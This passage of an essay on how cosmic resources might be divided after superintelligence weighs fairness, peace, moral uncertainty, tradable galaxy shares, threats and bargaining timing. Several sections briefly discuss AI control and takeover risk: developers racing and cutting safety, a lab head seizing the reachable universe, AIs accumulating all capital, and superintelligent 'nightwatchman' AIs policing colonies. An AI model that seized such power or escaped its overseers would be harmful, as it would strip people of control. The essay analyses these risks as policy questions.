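Sorting by distance does not help when two groups want the same place, such as a disputed holy site. It also does not satisfy someone who cannot accept what others do, however far away they live. A person who thinks wild nature is full of terrible suffering will not approve of preserving it on Earth. But if she thinks twice as much suffering is twice as bad, she will care far more about what happens in 20 billion galaxies than on one planet, so she may still accept the bargain.

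### Fairness

Some reasons for sharing would apply even if it required giving up a lot. Developing superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who had no say in it. The *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* summarize the argument that everyone should therefore benefit, because anyone who forces others to take a risk owes them a share of the reward.

A strict totalist gives fairness no weight of its own. A more moderate totalist can agree that everyone is owed compensation for bearing the risk, but ask how much. Policy C would give every living person millions of stars, surely more than most people would demand, and it could divide the human share equally. Fairness among living people therefore strongly supports giving them equal amounts, but only weakly supports giving them the whole cosmos.

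Equal claims may also extend beyond humans. Shulman and Bostrom argue that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their minds run on. They warn that anyone defending special privileges for humans should first consider how people once used similar arguments to justify oppressing other groups.

### Peace

Sharing can also make conflict less likely. In Tomasik's example, two groups race to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what humans can. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50. As a compromise, the welfarists could eliminate 60% of the suffering animals, starting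 with the insects that ecologists care about least, and replace some of the others with lifelike robots or painless simulations. This might guarantee each side 60.

Policy C offers much larger gains. If humans who want A and totalists who want B have equal chances of winning, and each side considers the other's victory worthless, both expect 50% of what they want. Under C the totalists get 99.99% and the humans get at least 90%. The totalists should refuse only if their chance of winning outright is above 99.99%.

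Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers racing to build superintelligence might invest less in safety and refuse to delay development to test their methods of control. A credible promise to share would make losing the race less frightening. That alone can give a totalist reason to share. Even if she expected to win everything, she would gain in expectation by conceding 0.01% of resources if doing so lowered the risk of extinction by more than about a hundredth of a percentage point.

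But this argument favors sharing only with people who could otherwise cause trouble. Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect each side's power rather than any ideal of equality, so a group with no prospect of winning has little to bargain with. He also notes that some agents would rather fight, though he thinks they are rare. For example, if the value of a happy brain grew with the square of its size, half the matter in the universe would yield only a quarter of the value, and a coin toss for all of it would be better than a guaranteed half. A totalist with linear values is indifferent between the two, so she gains from peace only if it prevents destruction or gives her more than her chance of winning is worth.

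A totalist might also fear that settlers who stop to build good lives will lose the galaxies to rivals who care only about expanding. Shulman has argued that the settlers can expand at nearly full speed until no unclaimed galaxies remain, and only then start building. The instructions for building those lives later would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. Even if they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall only a hundredth of a light-year behind over 10 billion light-years. The plan depends on the instructions surviving billions of years of copying, which digital error correction makes easier.

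Tomasik thinks a division would be easiest to agree on before the first probes leave. The Virgo Supercluster is 110 million light-years across, so a single round of negotiation at its center would take 110 million years. The groups could each take different regions, or send the same compromise everywhere so that no one would gain by settling more than a fair share. He prefers to have every group represented in each galaxy, because they could then keep one another in check without waiting for distant inspectors.

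### Insurance against moral error

A totalist may be wrong about the best use of resources. Suppose she is 90% confident in totalism and 10% confident in a view on which only human flourishing matters and 0.01% of resources achieves 90% of the possible value. If she measures each view on a scale from 0 to 1, policy B, which devotes everything to the totalist's goal, has an expected value of 0.9. Policy C, which reserves 0.01% of resources for human flourishing, has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.9999 + 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.99. By choosing C, she gives up 0.00009 to gain 0.09, a thousand times as much.

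She can object that the two scales are not comparable, because far more is at stake if totalism is true. If the stakes are more than a thousand times as great under totalism, policy B is better. If the concession were one galaxy in 20 billion instead of 0.01%, the stakes would have to be about 2 billion times as great. Given Häggström's figures for the Milky Way, which differ by a factor of 10²¹, a totalist might accept even that ratio. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that, under some methods of handling moral uncertainty, she should spend everything on super-beneficiaries even if she thinks this is probably wrong. They find it more plausible that she should set aside at least some resources for existing humans.

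A pluralist who is unsure between two moral views can divide resources between them with little loss of expected value only if one view is satiable, meaning that a small share is enough to mostly satisfy it. If both views are linear, so that value grows in proportion to resources, splitting the resources reduces risk but does not increase expected value. She would do better to give everything to the use with the higher expected value.

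Bostrom (2024) has since offered another reason for humility. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, he suggests that norms may already exist in the cosmos, based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", and that humanity may have moral and prudential reasons to build AI that respects them. He thinks that insisting on human norms no matter what "may be objectionable and unwise". A totalist could reply that it is highly speculative whether such norms exist and what they require. But the warning applies to her as much as to anyone who wants to keep the whole cosmos for humans.

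### Shares for persons and shares for views

Many of these arguments support giving resources to moral views, which is different from giving each person an equal share. Policy C gives humans one ten-thousandth of what they would get if they divided everything among themselves. It is pluralist because it satisfies two kinds of values, even though it treats the two groups very unequally. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin says that giving each person one ten-billionth of the accessible universe feels "kind of wasteful", since he can't see why he would need an entire galaxy. He would prefer to guarantee existing humans comfortable lives and share much of the rest with new beings.

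Shulman explains in the same interview why strict equality among persons could be disastrous for humans if AIs count as persons. Suppose a government divides the income from natural resources equally among 10 billion humans, making them all very rich. Then it has to include a trillion AIs, and later a billion trillion. Many of them need far less than a human to survive, and those that spend their income on copying themselves soon outnumber the rest. Each share shrinks until it is only enough to support the cheapest AI that qualifies for one, and a human cannot survive on that amount. Shulman expects people to avoid this with institutions that favor humans, such as pensions or an endowment that governments cannot later tax away.

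Giving shares to views avoids this problem, since a view does not need more resources merely because it has more adherents. If each satiable view needs one galaxy, a million such views would use 0.005% of the reachable galaxies. If each needs 0.01% of all resources, a thousand views would use 10%. However, someone would have to decide what counts as a separate view, or people could claim more galaxies by inventing new views. Equal shares for persons require no such judgment, which is an advantage for a rule that billions of people have to accept.

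Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise like policy C is harder to maintain than to describe. AIs that run a million times as fast as humans would experience a million years in each calendar year, during which they might reconsider the human share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and who design their successors to want the same. They compare this to how societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, the disabled and white rhinos. They also ask whether it is wrong to engineer minds to consent, since many people would object to designing children that way. If the digital minds were strict utilitarians, they would have no principled reason to keep the bargain, because simple utilitarianism implies that super-beneficiaries, once they exist, should have all the resources, even if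 humanity perishes.

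## When trade between values keeps most of the value and when it fails

Under policy C, somebody decides in advance how much humans and digital minds receive. If people instead start with equal shares and can trade them, a totalist's outcome depends mostly on how many other owners want galaxies as much as she does.

### One hundred shares

Suppose 100 people each own 1% of cosmic resources. One is a totalist who thinks every use of them except her preferred one is worthless. The other 99 have satiable values, and each needs only a hundredth of her share to get nearly everything she wants. If they give the totalist the rest for little in return, she ends up with 1% + 99 × 0.99%, or about 99% of all resources.

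Now suppose that nine of the 99 hold linear values of other kinds. One wants to fill space with temples, another with copies of himself. These nine want to buy shares and won't sell their own. The 90 satiable owners still give up 99% of their holdings, or 89.1 shares. If the ten buyers split this surplus evenly, each gets 8.91 shares in addition to her original one, so the totalist has about 9.9% of all resources. If n owners in total hold linear values, she gets 1 + 0.99 × (100 − n)/n percent. A single rival reduces her holding to about 49.5%, and 49 rivals reduce it to about 2%. If nobody may sell, she has 1% regardless of the number of rivals.

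These results assume that the surplus sells at a low price. A satiable owner has no use for her surplus, so she gains from selling it for almost anything, but she may realize how much the totalist wants it and hold out for more. If the 99 satiable owners in the first case bargained as a bloc and kept half the surplus for monuments, the totalist would end up with 50%. The even split also assumes the ten buyers are equally rich. If they bought in proportion to their wealth, and the totalist had 1% of their combined wealth, she would end up with 1.9%.

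In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a commenter doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of owners. He is partly right. If 1% of people are totalists of average wealth, spending everything they have would let them offer each of the other owners about 1% of what that owner already has. An owner with no use for distant galaxies should accept, but one with even a mild attachment to them might not. The commenter expects some people to keep their claims so that whoever lives there will worship them. Totalists could also trade away their own nearby stars, as in the Milky Way bargain, but they have few to offer.

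### How common rival values might be

In their essay on convergence for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess how many rivals altruists will have. If one person in N has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, they guess that altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with approximately linear preferences of any kind. If the altruists' own preferences are linear, this guess implies that about one person in ten has linear preferences, whatever N is. When N is 100, there are nine rivals for each altruist, as in the example.

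On this guess, cheap trade multiplies the altruists' holdings by about ten, but it may still leave them with very little. If only one person in a million is an altruist, trade raises their share from a millionth of all resources to a hundred-thousandth. Without rivals, the same group could have bought nearly everything.

The guess could easily be wrong in either direction. Few people today have any preferences about the cosmos as a whole, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But people who become millions of times richer will satisfy their ordinary wants and turn to whatever they still want more of. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these remaining wants need not be altruistic. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want larger works of art than a rival has. They estimate that billionaires give away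 about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion their wealth could earn at a 5% return. This is weak evidence about people with galaxies, since many billionaires may plan to give later, but it doesn't suggest that wealth alone makes people generous.

Altruists may also be rivals. If two classical utilitarians each think the other's favorite minds are nearly worthless, they compete for resources as much as either would with someone who wants copies of himself. A totalist should therefore count as allies only those who agree with her on details such as which minds are most valuable.

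She could still trade with these rivals if they found a hybrid good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that linear views will often have one. If each view's best use of resources is very specific, a compromise use is unlikely to beat keeping the resources separate. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than dissimilar ones. In their example, Annie and Bob both value worship but disagree about which deity deserves it, and nobody can worship both at once. Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, has more to offer either of them than they have to offer each other.

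### Threats

In an honest trade, each party can walk away and be no worse off than if they had never met. Threats remove that protection. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, she uses them for things he thinks worthless, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer.

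Threats that people carry out do the most damage when bad outcomes take fewer resources to produce than good ones, or when bad outcomes count for more. If the same resources can produce a hundred times as much bad as good, the bad from using 1% of the cosmos to carry out threats would outweigh the good from the other 99%. Threats can also ruin a totalist without being carried out, because she may keep giving up resources to stop people from acting on them. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, which would leave them at a disadvantage.

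No one knows how often this would happen. Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because they worry that spreading the ideas would make threats more likely, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into it closely. A law against threats is the obvious remedy, but groups that expect to profit from threats have a reason to resist one, and Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that every group would agree to it or that it would last.

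### Results for different moral views

Moorhouse and MacAskill combine these points by asking which moral views imply that trade would lead to a mostly-great future. The middle column of the table assumes that people devote a small but meaningful fraction of resources to carrying out threats. Views that count good and bad together subtract the bad from the good before applying any limit.

| If the correct view has | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
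|---|---|---|
| An upper limit, counts good and bad together, and gives bad no great extra weight | Likely | Likely |
| An upper limit, counts good and bad together, and gives bad much more weight | Unlikely | Likely |
| An upper limit, and counts good and bad separately | Unlikely, and the total may be zero or negative | Likely |
| No upper limit, and gives bad no great extra weight | Uncertain, and plausible only if other common views are unusually compatible with it | Probably not, with the same exception |
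| No upper limit, and gives bad much more weight | Unlikely | Probably not, with the same exception |

Preventing threats therefore helps most of the views with a limit. But the result in the third row is less secure than it looks, because on some of those views even a little ordinary cruelty would still spoil the future.

The last two rows matter most for the dispute with totalists. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that some form of trade or compromise is the most likely route to a mostly-great future, but they concede that it probably won't lead to one if the correct view is linear. A mostly-great future needs more than half of the achievable value, and in the example a single equally rich rival keeps the totalist below half. The pluralist reply works well if the totalist is surrounded by people who want little, but she can't be sure of that.

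These arguments have nevertheless made MacAskill more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he estimated that the future, given survival, would achieve less than 1% of its potential value in expectation. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade moved his estimate closer to 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5–10%. This figure averages over his uncertainty about both morality and events. It could reflect a small chance of a nearly perfect future or a high chance of a mediocre one, so a totalist can't infer from it what share she would get.

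### Shares that people can sell

The *AI 2040* scenario, written by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, includes tradable shares. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project left the auction of galaxies out of the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington. The details are in an epilogue and a Space Governance Supplement.

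In the epilogue, everyone receives tickets worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. Settlers may not practice slavery or torture. People can sell their claims for assets on Earth, and the wealthy end up with much more of space than everyone else. A tenth of resources goes to people who behaved altruistically. One option in the supplement is to make people wait before they can sell, which it calls somewhat paternalistic. Another is to release resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

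The LessWrong critique of the epilogue would bar owners from selling their shares, borrowing against them or leasing them for a thousand years. Its author grants that this would block some trades that benefit both sides, but replies that the law already forbids people to sell their organs or sell themselves into slavery. He doubts that galaxies would lie idle, because an owner could at least mine hers and send the output home. This would do little to reassure a totalist, who wants the galaxies put to a particular use.

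A ban on sales protects equality by blocking the trade that pluralists rely on. In the 100-share example, the totalist loses 98 percentage points under the ban if she has no rivals, and about nine points if she has nine rivals. A free market also has a drawback for her, because it favors rich buyers whether or not their values are good.

Whether the ban harms the owners depends on whether their values really are satiable. If more galaxies mean more years of life, as the critique assumes, an owner who sells cheaply is making a terrible mistake. Well-informed owners would refuse to sell, so the ban would block few trades. If a small part of an owner's share is enough for her, the ban protects her from a loss she would barely notice. A compromise would make the first hundredth of each share unsellable and allow trade in the rest. In the example, the totalist would lose nothing, because the satiable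 owners keep that much anyway. Everyone would have a secure living, but holdings would be unequal, since each of the ten buyers would end up with about a thousand times as much as each seller.

### Bargaining early or late

The share of space a totalist has to give up may also depend on when people bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with Nash bargaining, a model in which the parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over having no agreement. Suppose a man values a comfortable life at 1 and owning all of space at another 0.01, and his comfort takes a negligible part of cosmic resources. He bargains with a totalist, and neither gets anything without a deal. While he is poor, the product is greatest if he gets his comfortable life and she gets all of space. Once he is sure of being comfortable even without a deal, he can gain only space, and the product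 is greatest when they split it in half.

A totalist therefore has a reason to reach a deal before everyone becomes rich. Staged release works against her because owners at each later stage will have fewer unmet needs and may charge more for their galaxies.

But people who bargain early know very little about what they are dividing. *Carving Up the Future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed to partition the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493. They had accounts of a single voyage to the Caribbean but no maps, and Columbus thought he had reached Asia. A totalist who trades for galaxies before she knows which minds can feel pleasure may fill them with minds that can't. Since she could lose nearly all their value, it might be worth accepting worse terms in exchange for time to find out.

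Waiting helps only if people use the time to reconsider. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter predicts that some religious believers will tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that others will copy them to show their loyalty. Another expects this to affect only a small share of the cosmos and doubts that dogmatic settlers would hold the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years. Neither commenter has much evidence, but the first prediction requires only a competent assistant and a few people who want to use it this way.

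### Majority bans and concentrated power

Even if sales are legal, voters could forbid what the totalist bought her galaxies to do. If the 90 satiable owners in the example found minds designed for bliss repugnant, they would lose little by outlawing them, while the totalist might lose almost everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that majorities may ban things that matter greatly to a minority, and that people may vote to show which group they belong to rather than for good reasons.

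A ban on torture, however, would prevent many of the worst threats. But it is hard to draft rules that stop cruelty without stopping everything unfamiliar. The supplement to *AI 2040* acknowledges that defining torture may take considerable reflection by superintelligent AI. Replying to comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, a co-author of the scenario said that people should mostly hand such philosophical questions over to AIs by then, but agreed that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult.

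Trade also needs at least one person in control to hold the correct view. If one person in 100 holds it and ten people picked at random control everything, the chance that at least one of them holds it is about 10%. With 1,000 people in control, the chance is above 99.99%. Real rulers are not a random sample, and people who seek that much power may be less likely than others to hold the correct view.

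Control could become concentrated before anyone distributes the galaxies. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make it permanent by seizing the solar system's resources. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* argues that the head of an AI company might much prefer ruling the reachable universe to being a trillionaire, and would need to buy off only a few other people. Someone in that position would have little reason to honor equal shares, and without those shares the satiable owners would have no galaxies to sell.

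### Whether agreements and property would last

Many trades would have to last for millions of years across distances that make cheating hard to detect. In its proposal for policing settlements, Forethought imagines that Earl, on Earth, agrees to run hedonium in exchange for Andy running copies of Earl in the Andromeda galaxy. From a distance, a computer running hedonium probably looks much like one running Earls. If Andy cheated, Earl would have run hedonium for over 2 million years by the time the news reached him. A ban on selling shares would make this problem worse, because owners who could not exchange galaxies would have to rely on promises about how each uses their own.

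Forethought's solution is to put a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", on every probe and keep it more powerful than the colony it watches. People could ask it to enforce their contracts, and it could stop settlers from creating vast suffering, which would also stop them from carrying out the worst threats. But a flaw common to all the nightwatchmen would endanger every colony at once, and bad rules might be permanent. Forethought itself would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the AIs would enforce only a narrow code. If a vote could add prohibitions to that code, the nightwatchmen would enforce a majority's ban as reliably as they enforce contracts.

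*Dos Capital* asks why anyone would respect ownership of galaxies indefinitely when property rights may not last even on Earth. It adds that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will earn the best returns and end up with all of it. In that case, human owners might lose control long before settlers reached most of the galaxies.

Democracies might also take the galaxies back. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander considers it fairly likely that voters would tax the fortunes of "immortal unemployed plutocrats" until wealth became equal again. Such taxes could also undo a totalist's purchases. The very low price that makes the trade so good for her would make it look like a swindle to later voters. She might be safe from them once her settlers had gone too far for anyone from Earth to follow, but by then she could not correct the settlers if they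 abandoned her plans.
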